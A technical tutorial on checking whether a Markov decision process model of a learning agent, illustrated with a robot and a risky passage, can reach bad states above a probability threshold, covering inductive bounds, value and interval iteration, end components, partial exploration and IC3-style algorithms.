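# Checking whether a Markov decision process model of a learning agent can reach bad states with probability above a threshold

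## Markov decision processes, bad states and the threshold question

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical description of a system that behaves partly at random to compute how likely the system is to do something its designers care about. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical form of the task, in which a program takes a model and a formally stated property and decides whether the property's probability is above or below a threshold. Storm and PRISM are two such programs. Engineers have used the technique on wireless protocols and randomised distributed algorithms. It also suits learning agents because its usual model, the Markov decision process, is the standard model in planning, robotics and reinforcement learning for an agent that acts in an uncertain world.

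A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. At least one action is available in each state, and each available action has a probability distribution over next states. The model assigns no probabilities to the choice of action, only to the state that follows it. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state, an assumption that is especially important when the agent learns.

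Some of the states are bad, such as a collision, a leaked password or an empty battery far from the charger. *PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020) introduces an algorithm for checking how likely an MDP is to reach them. Given an MDP, a set of bad states and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, the problem is to prove or refute that the maximal probability of ever reaching a bad state from the initial state is at most λ. The MDP is safe for that λ if the claim holds and unsafe otherwise. With λ = 0, the question is only whether the agent can reach a bad state at all, which is ordinary model checking without probabilities.

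### A robot with a risky passage

A small example is enough for most of what follows. A robot has to get from its starting point to the end of a job, and can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast often takes it into a narrow passage, where it may crash or have to turn back.

| State | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| start | fast | passage 0.5, done 0.5 |
| start | slow | passage 0.1, done 0.9 |
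| passage | (only one) | start 0.4, crash 0.2, done 0.4 |
| done | (only one) | done 1 |
| crash (bad) | (only one) | crash 1 |

The probability that the robot crashes is undefined until we specify how it chooses its actions. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) shows formally that probabilities over whole runs of an MDP exist only after a policy resolves every open choice. A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule for picking the next action. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) defines it generally as any function from the history so far, including states and actions, to a probability distribution over the actions now available. A policy can therefore depend on the whole history and choose actions at random.

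Once a policy fixes the choices in an MDP, only random transitions remain, and they form the induced Markov chain. If the policy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the chain has the same states as the MDP. If the policy depends on the history, each history becomes a separate state, and the chain is infinite even when the MDP is finite.

Let x be the robot's probability of crashing from start and y its probability of crashing from passage. Under "always fast", x = 0.5y and y = 0.4x + 0.2. Substituting gives y = 0.2y + 0.2, so y = 0.25 and x = 0.125. Under "always slow", x = 0.1y and y = 0.04y + 0.2, so y = 5/24 (about 0.208) and x = 1/48 (about 0.021). If the robot has some memory and drives fast the first time and slowly after any return, its probability of crashing from start is about 0.104, which is between the other two values.

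The maximal reachability probability is the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any policy. There are infinitely many policies, and most are more complicated than these three, so it isn't obvious that 0.125 is the maximum.

### Why the worst policy needs no memory

In a finite MDP, some memoryless, deterministic policy always attains the maximum probability of reaching a bad state. The robot has only two such policies, "always fast" and "always slow", so comparing their probabilities gives the maximum. Intuitively, the future risk depends on where the robot is and what it does next. If a policy ran a higher risk after one history than after another that ended in the same state, someone who wanted to maximise the risk could use the riskier behaviour in both cases.

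In the lecture notes *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Katoen (2018) turns this into a construction. Let x(s) be the maximal probability of reaching a bad state from state s.

1. In each state, delete every action that falls short of the maximum. An action survives only if the average of x over its successors equals x(s).
2. Using the surviving actions alone, count for each state the smallest number of steps to a bad state.
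3. In each state, pick a surviving action that has some chance of moving one step closer.

The resulting policy is memoryless and deterministic. The crash probabilities of its induced chain solve a system of linear equations, which has only one solution if states with no route to a bad state get the value 0. The numbers x(s) solve the same system, so each x(s) equals the crash probability from s.

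The proof fails without the counting in step 2. For example, the robot could have a third action at start, "wait", which leaves it where it is. The maximal risk after waiting is still 0.125, so "wait" passes the first step, yet a robot that waits forever never crashes. The distance rule excludes "wait" because start is two steps from crash and waiting brings the robot no nearer. Forejt and colleagues also warn that picking any maximising action is not enough to get a worst policy from a list of computed probabilities.

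The theorem also applies only to reachability. Katoen gives a small MDP in which the goal is to visit two states, and each action leads to only one of them. Both memoryless policies achieve this with probability 0, while a policy that alternates between the actions achieves it with probability 1. For such properties, the modeller has to put the relevant memory into the state ("has visited the first one already"), which turns the question back into one of reachability, over more states.

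### The Bellman operator and inductive bounds

Knowing that the worst policy is memoryless doesn't make it practical to try them all. With two actions in each of 100 states there are 2^100 candidates. The usual route goes through an operator on lists of values. Let F assign to each state a number between 0 and 1. The Bellman operator Φ produces a new list from F:

- Φ(F)(s) = 1 if s is bad;
- otherwise Φ(F)(s) = the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of Σ P(s, a, t) · F(t), where t runs over all states and P(s, a, t) is the probability of moving from s to t under a.

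Φ recomputes the value of each state from the values of its successors, assuming the agent takes the worst action. The maximal reachability probabilities don't change under this recomputation, so they form a fixed point of Φ. Φ can have other fixed points. In the robot example, assigning 1 to every state also gives a fixed point, because "done" leads only to itself and Φ therefore leaves its value unchanged, whatever that value is. The true probabilities are the least fixed point, meaning that in every state they are no larger than the values of any other fixed point.

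This is what makes a short proof of safety possible. Suppose somebody offers a list F with Φ(F) ≤ F, so that recomputing raises no value anywhere. Such an F is an inductive bound, and every inductive bound lies at or above the least fixed point. Batz and colleagues use this rule under the name of Park's lemma. If in addition F(start) ≤ λ, then

maximal reachability probability from start ≤ F(start) ≤ λ,

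and the MDP is safe.

For a finite MDP, the argument starts with the list that is 0 everywhere, which is below F. Φ preserves order, so applying it to both lists leaves the first below Φ(F), which is itself below F. However many times this step is repeated, the growing list never exceeds F. After n + 1 applications, it holds the maximal probability of reaching a bad state within n steps, and as n grows these probabilities approach the unbounded probability. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, derive the rule from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a more general result about ordered sets, and have checked the soundness proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

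For the robot, let λ be 0.15, and let the values be 0.15 for start, 0.3 for passage, 0 for done and 1 for crash. At start, "fast" gives 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 and "slow" gives 0.03, so the recomputed value is 0.15, no higher than before. At passage, it is 0.4 · 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.26, which is below 0.3. Done and crash keep their values. This shows that no policy crashes with probability above 0.15, without finding the worst policy or the exact answer.

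The bound has slack, since with start at 0.15 and done at 0, any value for passage between 0.26 and 0.3 would have worked. At λ = 0.125, only 0.25 works. An algorithm that searches for an inductive bound therefore has fewer values to choose from as the threshold gets closer to the maximum probability of reaching a bad state.

A failed check, however, doesn't show whether the MDP is unsafe or the list was poorly chosen. If we raise the value of passage to 0.4, every number in the list is still a true upper bound on the corresponding probability. But "fast" now gives 0.2 at start, which is more than 0.15, so the list is not inductive. If the MDP is safe, at least one list passes the check, namely the exact probabilities.

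Linear programming finds that list directly. Each state has a variable, fixed at 1 for crash and at 0 for states that cannot reach a bad state. Each remaining variable must be at least the average of its successors for every action, and the program minimises the sum of the variables. For the robot, this means minimising x + y subject to x ≥ 0.5y, x ≥ 0.1y and y ≥ 0.4x + 0.2. A list satisfies these constraints exactly when it is inductive, and the minimum is x = 0.125, y = 0.25. Katoen notes that a computer can therefore settle the threshold question in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. In practice, however, Brázdil and colleagues report that linear programming often performs worse than other approaches once a system has more than a few thousand states.

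### Why a refutation takes more than one path

In ordinary model checking, a single path from the initial state to a bad state refutes the claim that bad states are unreachable, and anyone can replay the path to check it. When the claim is about probability, such a path still shows that a bad state can be reached, but it gives little information about whether the probability of reaching one exceeds the threshold λ.

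With λ = 0.11, the robot's MDP is unsafe because the maximum probability of a crash is 0.125. The most likely path to a crash takes "fast" from start to passage and then goes to crash. Its probability is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, so no single path exceeds λ. The next most likely path goes round the loop once (start, passage, start, passage, crash) and has probability 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.02. Together the two paths have probability 0.12, which exceeds 0.11 and refutes the claim that the MDP is safe.

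The paths in such a set must all belong to one policy. The path by "slow" through passage to crash has probability 0.02, which together with the fast path's 0.1 also adds up to 0.12. These two paths are not a counterexample, though, because the robot leaves start for the first time either fast or slowly. If it decides by tossing a coin, their combined probability is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.02, not the sum.

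The number of paths needed depends on how close λ is to the true probability. Each further trip round the loop multiplies a path's probability by 0.2, so the paths under "always fast" have probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.004, 0.0008, 0.00016 and so on. For λ = 0.1249, the first four are not quite enough, since they add up to 0.1248, but the fifth, which is ten steps long, brings the total to 0.12496. Five paths are still manageable, but a loop that is more likely to repeat can require many more. For example, a robot that always enters the passage, turns back with probability 0.998, and crashes or finishes with probability 0.001 each will eventually crash with probability 0.5. Refuting λ = 0.49 for this robot takes nearly 2,000 paths, the longest of them thousands of steps long, and they differ only in the number of trips round the loop.

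Finding the paths is a solved problem once the policy is fixed. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, reduced the search for the most probable path in a Markov chain to a shortest-path problem. They replaced each probability with its negative logarithm, so that multiplying probabilities becomes adding lengths. Algorithms that list the k shortest paths can then find the smallest refuting set. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in their survey *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, stress that model checking doesn't produce such sets itself, so finding them requires separate algorithms.

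In borderline cases, no finite set of paths is enough to refute a claim. If the claim were that the crash probability is strictly below 0.125, it would be false, but adding more paths would only bring their total probability closer to 0.125 without reaching it. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show that for a broad class of safety properties, sets of runs, tree-shaped models and plain Markov chains are not expressive enough to refute every false claim. They propose using a small MDP, essentially a piece of the original that already violates the property. For the robot, the piece containing start, passage and crash is enough, and its one loop represents all the infinitely many paths. Finding the smallest such piece is NP-complete, so it is probably impractical for large models, but finding a piece from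 which nothing more can be removed is quick.

A proof of safety consists of one number per state, and checking it means looking at each state and its immediate successors. Showing that the model is unsafe instead involves a policy and enough of its behaviour, over enough steps, for the total probability of reaching a bad state to exceed λ.

### Where the learning agent goes in the model

None of this has mentioned learning. There are several places to put it, and the verdict means something different in each.

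The most cautious option is to leave the agent's choices open and bound the probability of reaching a bad state under the worst policy. Forejt and colleagues list what open choices can represent: an unknown environment, concurrent components that run in an unpredictable order, undecided parts of the design, or the influence of a controller. Open choices can also represent an agent whose future behaviour nobody can predict. However, this bound is pessimistic, because for λ = 0.05 the robot counts as unsafe if it could drive fast, even if no sensible training process would ever leave it doing so.

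Alternatively, one can wait until training is over and check the policy it produced. Fixing the policy turns the model into a Markov chain, and the check covers that policy alone. If the trained robot always drives slowly, its crash probability is 1/48, so it passes at λ = 0.05. This result no longer applies once further training changes the policy. If the policy has internal memory, each state of the chain must combine the robot's situation with the contents of that memory.

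In both cases somebody has to supply the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. The third possibility is to learn the model from data. Brázdil and colleagues distinguish the setting in which the probabilities are known exactly from the one in which an algorithm can only try actions and observe what happens. In the second setting, the algorithm can guarantee at best that its answer is probably close to the truth, with a small chance of a serious error. Volk and colleagues describe a related model, the interval MDP, in which the modeller gives a range for a transition probability instead of a single number.

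Suppose the robot's 0.2 probability of crashing in the passage was estimated from ten crashes in 50 trips. If the true probability were 0.3 (and 0.3 for done), ten or fewer crashes would still occur about 8% of the time. "Always fast" would then crash with probability 0.1875, which is above λ = 0.15, so the proof for that threshold would be correct for the model but not for the actual robot.

### A learner is a policy too

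The first option has the advantage of covering the agent while it is still learning. A learner changes its behaviour in response to what has happened to it, perhaps with some random exploration. Under the general definition, a policy can be any rule that maps the history so far to a distribution over next actions, so the whole learning process, including its updates, is one history-dependent policy. The maximum ranges over all such policies.

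The earlier inductive bound gives the states the values 0.15, 0.3, 0 and 1. From start, which has value 0.15, the expected value of the next state is 0.15 after "fast" and 0.03 after "slow". From passage, which has value 0.3, it is 0.26. However the robot chooses its actions, the expected value of its state never rises above the initial 0.15. Since crash has value 1 and no value is negative, the probability of having crashed by any given step is at most the expected value at that step, so at most 0.15. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, prove the general version for two-player games, which include MDPs as the special case where one player is passive. Their condition must hold after every history, which an inductive bound guarantees.

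These results assume that the model is correct. It must contain every action the learner might discover, and its state must include everything that affects what happens next. Accurate averages are not enough. Suppose the floor is wet on half of all runs and dry on the others, and that "fast" leads to the passage with probability 0.9 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one. Over many runs, the first departure still leads to the passage half the time, as in the table. But "always fast" now crashes with probability 0.281 on wet runs and 0.021 on dry ones, which averages to 0.151. That is above the model's maximum of 0.125 and slightly above the 0.15 that the inductive bound was meant to guarantee. The four-state model fails here because it cannot represent the fact that a robot that turns back on a wet floor meets the same wet floor again. A learner that can see the floor and adapt to it could depart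 even further from the model. Adding the floor's condition to the state fixes the problem, but only if someone recognises that it matters.

### The threshold applies to one run

The threshold λ bounds the probability of a crash in one run from the initial state, but learners typically make many runs. If λ = 0.001 and each run starts afresh in the same MDP, each run has at least a 0.999 chance of ending without a crash, whatever the learner learned in earlier runs. The chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash is then at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The probability of at least one crash can therefore be as high as about 63%, even though the MDP is safe for λ = 0.001.

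Keeping the total risk over those 1,000 runs to 1% requires a threshold of about 0.00001 per run. The alternative is to model the entire deployment as a single run, with a counter in the state, which multiplies the number of states by the number of runs. Without the counter, "done" would lead back to "start" and the robot would set off endlessly, so the probability that it eventually crashes would be 1, even if it always drove slowly.

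## Two-sided bounds: when value iteration wrongly reports safety, and how to prevent it

Linear programming answers the threshold question exactly, but PRISM and Storm default to variants of value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman operator Φ to a list of values. The list starts with 1 for every bad state and 0 for all the others, and its values grow towards the maximal reachability probabilities from below.

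For the robot, the value of start runs 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.12, 0.12, 0.124 and so on, approaching 0.125. Each value is a lower bound on the true probability, so a value above λ shows that the model is unsafe, as 0.12 does for λ = 0.11. A value at or below λ doesn't show that the model is safe, because later rounds may raise it. To report that the model is safe, the program has to decide that the values have stopped growing, and that decision can be wrong.

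### Stopping when the values barely change

Value iteration usually stops once no value changes by more than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, between rounds. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) warns that this rule can end the computation far too early, because in some models probability moves so slowly that many successive rounds barely change the values.

One state is enough to show the problem. In each step, a parked robot has a probability of 10⁻⁷ of being hit by a vehicle, which is the bad state, and a probability of 10⁻⁷ of being taken indoors, where it stays safe permanently. Otherwise it remains parked. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability that a vehicle eventually hits it is 0.5. Value iteration gives the parked state the value 0 at first and 10⁻⁷ after one round. This change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷, which is five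 million times too small. It would declare the model safe even for λ = 0.001.

A relative tolerance, which compares the change with the value, helps only a little, because the size of the last change doesn't show how much the value will still grow. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the program would run for about 900,000 rounds and stop at about 0.083. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would bring the result to 0.45, but the original error would return if both events were a hundred times rarer.

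One can compute in advance a number of rounds after which value iteration is guaranteed to be close enough. Brázdil and colleagues point out that this number is exponential and far larger than necessary for most models. They also note that until about a decade before their 2024 paper, value iteration in the popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping.

### The Haddad–Monmege chain

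This kind of failure can occur without tiny transition probabilities. The Haddad–Monmege chain, a well-known test case, can be built from transitions of probability 1/2. *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two arms of n states each, leading from the initial state to opposite ends. Each step along an arm succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the process to the initial state. Reaching an end takes a long run of successes, so the estimate for the initial state stays at 0 until round n, when it rises to (1/2)ⁿ.

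*Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (Kori, Ascari and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Storm on a version with about 1,000 states and a true probability of 0.7. Storm's plain value iteration returned 0.5. The experiment used thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so the verdicts were still correct, but with a threshold of 0.6 Storm would have reported an unsafe model as safe. Storm's exact engine, which solves the equations with fractions instead of iterating, took 0.04 seconds on the same chain.

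Hartmanns and colleagues turned the chain, which has no actions to choose between, into an MDP by adding a "jump" action to the states along the arms. Jumping leads directly to one of the two ends, with probability 1/2 each. If one end is bad, jumping gives a risk of 0.5, but the worst policy reaches the bad end with probability 2/3 by moving along the arms and jumping only just before the safe end.

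In value iteration, jumping sets the estimates to 0.5 almost at once. The advantage of moving on appears first next to the bad end, and it halves with each state it passes on the way back to the beginning. With n = 20, it is less than a millionth by the time it gets there. Both Storm and mcsta, another model checker, returned 0.500 for this model. A check that the probability does not exceed 0.6 would again have wrongly passed, because the tools had chosen the wrong policy.

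### Interval iteration

Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by adding a second list of values that starts too high and comes down. This upper list starts at 0 for states that cannot reach a bad state, which a graph search finds quickly, and at 1 for all other states. Each round applies Φ to both lists. The true probability for each state always lies between its two values, so the difference between them bounds the error.

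For the robot, "done" has the value 0 and "crash" the value 1 in both lists. The other two states develop as follows:

| Round | Start, lower | Start, upper | Passage, lower | Passage, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.248 | 0.264 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.132 | 0.248 | 0.256 |

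After four rounds the lower bound for start is 0.12, so the probability is above the threshold if λ = 0.11. After five rounds the upper bound is 0.14, so the probability is below the threshold if λ = 0.15. A program that only has to answer a threshold question can stop as soon as either bound settles it, without waiting for the two bounds to meet.

The upper list is also an inductive bound in every round. The first application of Φ raises none of its values, and because Φ preserves order, later applications don't raise any either. A reader can check the verdict for λ = 0.15 by applying Φ once to the values 0.14 for start and 0.264 for passage. The results, 0.132 and 0.256, are both lower, so the proof holds regardless of how the program found the original values.

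The closer λ is to the true probability, the longer this takes. Refuting λ = 0.1249 takes ten rounds, the same as the number of steps in the longest path of the earlier counterexample. For λ = 0.125 exactly, the model is safe, but interval iteration never finishes because the upper bound approaches 0.125 without reaching it.

For the parked robot, interval iteration gives bounds of 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷ after one round. Because these are still far apart, the program continues instead of wrongly reporting safety. Proving that the probability is below λ = 0.6 takes about eight million rounds, which is quick for a single state but slow for a model with millions of states.

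### End components

In many models the upper bound never comes down. Suppose the robot again has the "wait" action at start, which doesn't change the maximal probability of a crash. The lower list is the same as before. In the upper list, the new value of start is the maximum over three actions, and "wait" contributes the old value of start, which is 1. So the upper bound for start stays at 1 in every round, and the bound for passage gets stuck at 0.4 · 1 + 0.2 = 0.6.

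The values 1 and 0.6 are a fixed point of Φ, but not the least one, and iteration from above converges to them instead of the true probabilities. The cause is an end component, which is a set of states and some of their actions, where the actions never lead out of the set and can take the process from any of its states to any other. A policy that uses only these actions can therefore keep the process in the set forever. Start with the action "wait" is an end component. The loop from start through passage and back is not, because each trip may end in "done" or "crash". "Done" is also an end component, and its upper value would have stayed at 1 if the graph search had not set it to 0.

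An end component can be much larger than one state. A model has one if, for example, a robot can drive back and forth between two rooms or a program can keep polling a server. Each state in the component can have an action that leads to another state whose upper bound is still 1, so none of the bounds ever falls. If learning agents have actions that they can repeat without consequence, end components are likely to be common in their models.

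The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state and delete the actions that only move around inside it. This leaves the maximal probabilities unchanged. Inside the component, a policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so it can use whichever exit is most dangerous, no matter where it entered. Two cases need no further computation:

- If the component contains a bad state, all its states get the value 1.
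- If it has no exit and no bad state, they all get the value 0.

In the robot example, collapsing deletes "wait" and restores the earlier table. Once the final states are the only end components left, every policy eventually reaches either a bad state or a state with value 0, and the two bounds converge.

### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Two later methods also give guaranteed bounds but aim to be faster. Sound value iteration computes both the probability that the process has reached a bad state within k steps and the probability that it has not but still could. The probability of reaching one after step k is at most the second probability multiplied by an upper bound on the risk from the states where that is still possible.

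One step is enough to compute the parked robot's risk v. After that step, a vehicle has hit the robot with probability 10⁻⁷, and the robot is back where it was, with the same risk v, with probability 1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷. So v = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷)v, which gives v = 0.5. Most models have many states that are still open, with different risks, so the method gives a range instead of a single number.

Optimistic value iteration runs plain value iteration from below until the values barely change. It then guesses an upper bound, for instance by adding a small amount to every value, and applies Φ to check the guess. If no value rises, the guess is an inductive bound. Otherwise the method continues iterating from below and guesses again later.

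After six rounds the robot's lower values are 0.124 and 0.248. Adding 0.01 to each gives 0.134 and 0.258, and Φ lowers these to 0.129 and 0.2536, so the guess is correct. For the parked robot, the same check catches the premature stop. Adding 10⁻⁶ to the reported 10⁻⁷ gives 1.1 · 10⁻⁶, which Φ raises to about 1.2 · 10⁻⁶, so the method rejects the guess and continues iterating.

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that guesses the values of certain states and then verifies them. In theory, this can save work when the guessed states divide the model into independent parts.

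### How reliable the programs are

Kori and colleagues also tried Storm's methods with guaranteed bounds. They left interval iteration and optimistic value iteration out of their results because they had seen both return incorrect answers. Sound value iteration gave the right answer for a Haddad–Monmege chain with 41 states in 1.6 seconds, but reached the 15-minute time limit on the chain with about 1,000 states. The mathematical guarantee applies to the algorithm, so a program that implements it can still return wrong answers because of bugs or rounding errors.

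In a more recent and much broader comparison, Hartmanns and colleagues ran each method on 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes. They had reference values for 71 of the problems and counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%. Plain value iteration was the fastest method, but it gave five wrong results in Storm and seven in mcsta.

In Storm, none of the three sound methods gave a wrong result. Interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems, while plain value iteration got 74 right. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave two wrong results, interval iteration gave 12 and sound value iteration gave 13. Hartmanns and colleagues believe that errors in mcsta's code for collapsing end components are at least part of the cause.

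These results leave little reason to rely on plain value iteration for a safety verdict, since in Storm the sound methods took somewhat longer but solved no fewer problems. The choice among sound methods matters less, because none was always fastest and switching between the two programs changed the running time about as much as switching methods. The guide recommends value iteration as the default, preferably the optimistic kind. An exact variant of value iteration made no errors but solved only 25 problems, and the best linear programming solver solved 47 correctly.

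Sound methods still perform differently on the slow chains. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) extends sound value iteration to models with two opposing players and compares it with a form of interval iteration. On 40 game benchmarks, each method needed fewer rounds on ten, and they tied on the other 20. Sound value iteration did particularly well on the Haddad–Monmege benchmark, where it efficiently handled the repeated returns to the beginning.

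### Exploring only part of the model

All the methods so far build the entire model and update every state in every round. Brázdil and colleagues report that value iteration still cannot handle models with more than a few million states, because of both memory and time. Two-sided bounds let the program leave some states out, because it can use 0 and 1 as the lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a bad state from any state it has not examined.

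Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, built an algorithm on this idea, which they adapted from a planning method called bounded real-time dynamic programming. It works like a learner that practises by trial and error:

1. Simulate a run from the initial state. In each state, take an action with the highest upper bound and draw the next state from the model's probabilities. End the run at a bad state or at a state known to be safe for good.
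2. Go back along the run from its end to its beginning. For each action taken, recompute both bounds as weighted averages over all possible next states, counting an unexplored state as 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper.
3. Repeat until the two bounds for the initial state are close enough.

Suppose the robot's first simulated run takes "fast" and ends in "done". The bounds for "fast" become 0 and 0.5, since half of its probability leads to the unexplored passage. "Slow" still has an upper bound of 1, so the next run takes it. If that run also ends in "done", the bounds for "slow" become 0 and 0.1. The upper bound for start is then 0.5, which proves that the probability of reaching a bad state is at most λ = 0.5, even though no run has entered the passage. The algorithm will never try "slow" again, because the upper bound for "fast" cannot fall below 0.125 and the upper bound for "slow"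 is only 0.1.

The bounds are correct even though the simulation is random, because the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and uses the simulated runs only to decide which states to update. An unlucky series of runs just makes the algorithm slower. Brázdil and colleagues also give a version for unknown probabilities, and in their 2024 paper they corrected a false statement and a flawed proof about that version.

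End components are a problem here too, because they can keep a simulated run from ending. With "wait" available, the algorithm would soon choose it every time, because the upper bound for "wait" stays at 1. The algorithm therefore interrupts runs that last too long, searches the states explored so far for end components, and collapses any it finds. It doesn't need the rest of the model for this.

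### The measured results

Brázdil and colleagues compared the algorithm with the fastest engine in PRISM on four families of models. The table below gives times for the largest model in each family, using a version of the algorithm that prioritizes next states whose two bounds are far apart. Two "mer" models tie for largest, and the table includes the one with the rarer event.

| Model | States | PRISM | Partial exploration |
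|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 s | 3.89 s |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 82.9 s | 0.43 s |
| firewire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 s | 7.90 s |
| mer | 26,583,064 | 250.7 s | 2.41 s |

On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. For the wireless protocol "wlan", partial exploration took about half a second at every model size, while PRISM's time rose from 7 seconds on the smallest version, with 345,000 states, to 83 seconds on the largest. Partial exploration also gave a stronger guarantee, because PRISM was using the unsound stopping rule, although its answers happened to be accurate on these models.

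Rare events can slow the algorithm down. In "mer", one parameter controls how likely the process is to enter states that the bounds depend on. When the algorithm drew next states purely by their probability, a run on the model with 17.7 million states took 10.9 seconds with one setting and 67 seconds with a setting that made those states hard to reach. Preferring next states with a wide gap between their bounds kept the time below three seconds both times. This matters for safety questions because the bad states are often ones that a typical simulation never reaches.

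The Partial Exploration Tool (PET) develops the approach further. *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) presents its second version, which also handles models with two opposing players. On those models it outperformed even tools that give no guarantee. Brázdil and colleagues (2024) summarise several evaluations of PET on MDPs. Some families of models allow speed-ups of several orders of magnitude or more, but on others PET has to explore practically the whole model and gains nothing.

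### When most states can be skipped

The difference depends on how much of the probability stays within a small set of states. If every policy stays within such a set with probability at least 0.999, then treating all other states as safe, or as bad, changes the maximal probability of reaching a bad state by at most 0.001. Hartmanns and colleagues call this set a core. The communication protocols in the experiments plausibly have small cores, since long series of lost messages or collisions account for many of their states but little of their probability.

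The opposite case is a robot whose first move takes it to one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely. Each unexplored room adds 0.001 to the gap between the bounds, so the algorithm has to visit at least 990 rooms to reduce the gap to 0.01. Fewer visits may be enough to check a threshold. If the robot is never at risk in any of the rooms, the algorithm can prove that the probability of reaching a bad state is at most λ = 0.2 after visiting only 800 of them.

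Refuting a threshold can take less exploration than proving one. To refute one, the algorithm only has to explore the states that one dangerous policy visits, until the lower bound exceeds λ. To prove one, it has to lower the upper bound of every action available in the initial state, and an action it has never tried keeps an upper bound of 1. If thousands of actions are available there, the algorithm has to try each at least once before it can prove the threshold.

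## PrIC3: proving a threshold with incrementally strengthened upper bounds

Value iteration and its sound variants approximate the probability of reaching a bad state and then compare it with λ. To prove safety, it is enough to find an inductive upper bound whose value for the initial state is at most λ. PrIC3 starts from λ and searches for such a bound directly, lowering the value of a state only when the proof requires it. Batz and colleagues adapted it from IC3, an algorithm for systems without probabilities.

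### How IC3 works without probabilities

To prove that a system without probabilities cannot reach a bad state, it is enough to find an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every initial state, contains no bad state, and has no steps leading out of it.

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* uses a small program to show why these sets can be hard to find. Two variables, x and y, start at 1. Each step adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y. y never falls below 1, but the set of all states with y ≥ 1 is not an inductive invariant, because it contains the state x = −1, y = 1, and the next step from there gives y = 0. The program never enters that state, but the proof has to exclude it. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 excludes it and makes the set inductive, because steps from the remaining states never make x negative or decrease y.

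In harder systems, several conditions may hold only because of one another, so none can be proved first. Bradley designed IC3 to prove conditions for a limited number of steps and extend them later. It keeps a sequence of sets of states F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ contains just the initial states. Fᵢ contains every state the system can reach in at most i steps, usually along with some that it cannot. Each frame contains the previous one, and every step from a state in one frame leads to a state in the next.

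IC3 extends the sequence as follows:

1. Ask a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that there are none, whether any state in the newest frame can reach a bad state in one step.
2. If there is such a state, try to remove it. This is possible if no other state in the previous frame leads to it. Otherwise the solver returns a predecessor, and IC3 first has to remove that one from the previous frame.
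3. If the chain of predecessors gets back to an initial state, it is a path to a bad state, and the system is unsafe.
4. When nothing in the newest frame can reach a bad state in one step, add another frame and carry forward every condition that still holds there. If two neighbouring frames become equal, no step leaves them, and the system is safe.

Removing states one at a time would take far too long for a circuit with hundreds of memory bits, so IC3 generalizes each removal. As *Predicting Lemmas in Generalization of IC3* (2024) explains, it drops variables from the description of the state for as long as the result still passes the check. If the state has the bits 1, 0, 0 and the description still passes without the second bit, IC3 removes every state that starts with 1 and ends with 0. In *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, which gave the method its other name,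 Een, Mishchenko and Brayton found that this generalization took about 80% of the running time.

Bradley's IC3 program came third in a hardware model checking competition in 2010, narrowly behind two mature systems that combined several methods. IC3 is still used to check hardware. According to *IC3-Evolve* (2026), which uses language models to improve IC3's heuristics, an "unsafe" verdict comes with a path that anyone can replay, and a "safe" verdict comes with an inductive invariant that anyone can check.

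### IC3 on Markov chains

A single path doesn't refute a claim about probability, so IC3 doesn't work unchanged on a probabilistic model. In *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction*, Polgreen, Brain and colleagues (2019) kept the frames as sets of states and handled the probabilities separately. Their algorithm, pIC3, checks Markov chains, so it applies only once a policy has fixed the agent's actions.

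pIC3 uses the frames to separate states that can never reach a bad state from "danger states", which may. When the SAT solver finds a step to a bad state or to a danger state, pIC3 records the step and its probability. The recorded steps give a system of linear inequalities, with a lower and an upper bound for each danger state. As in partial exploration, the lower bound treats everything not yet found as safe, and the upper bound treats it as bad.

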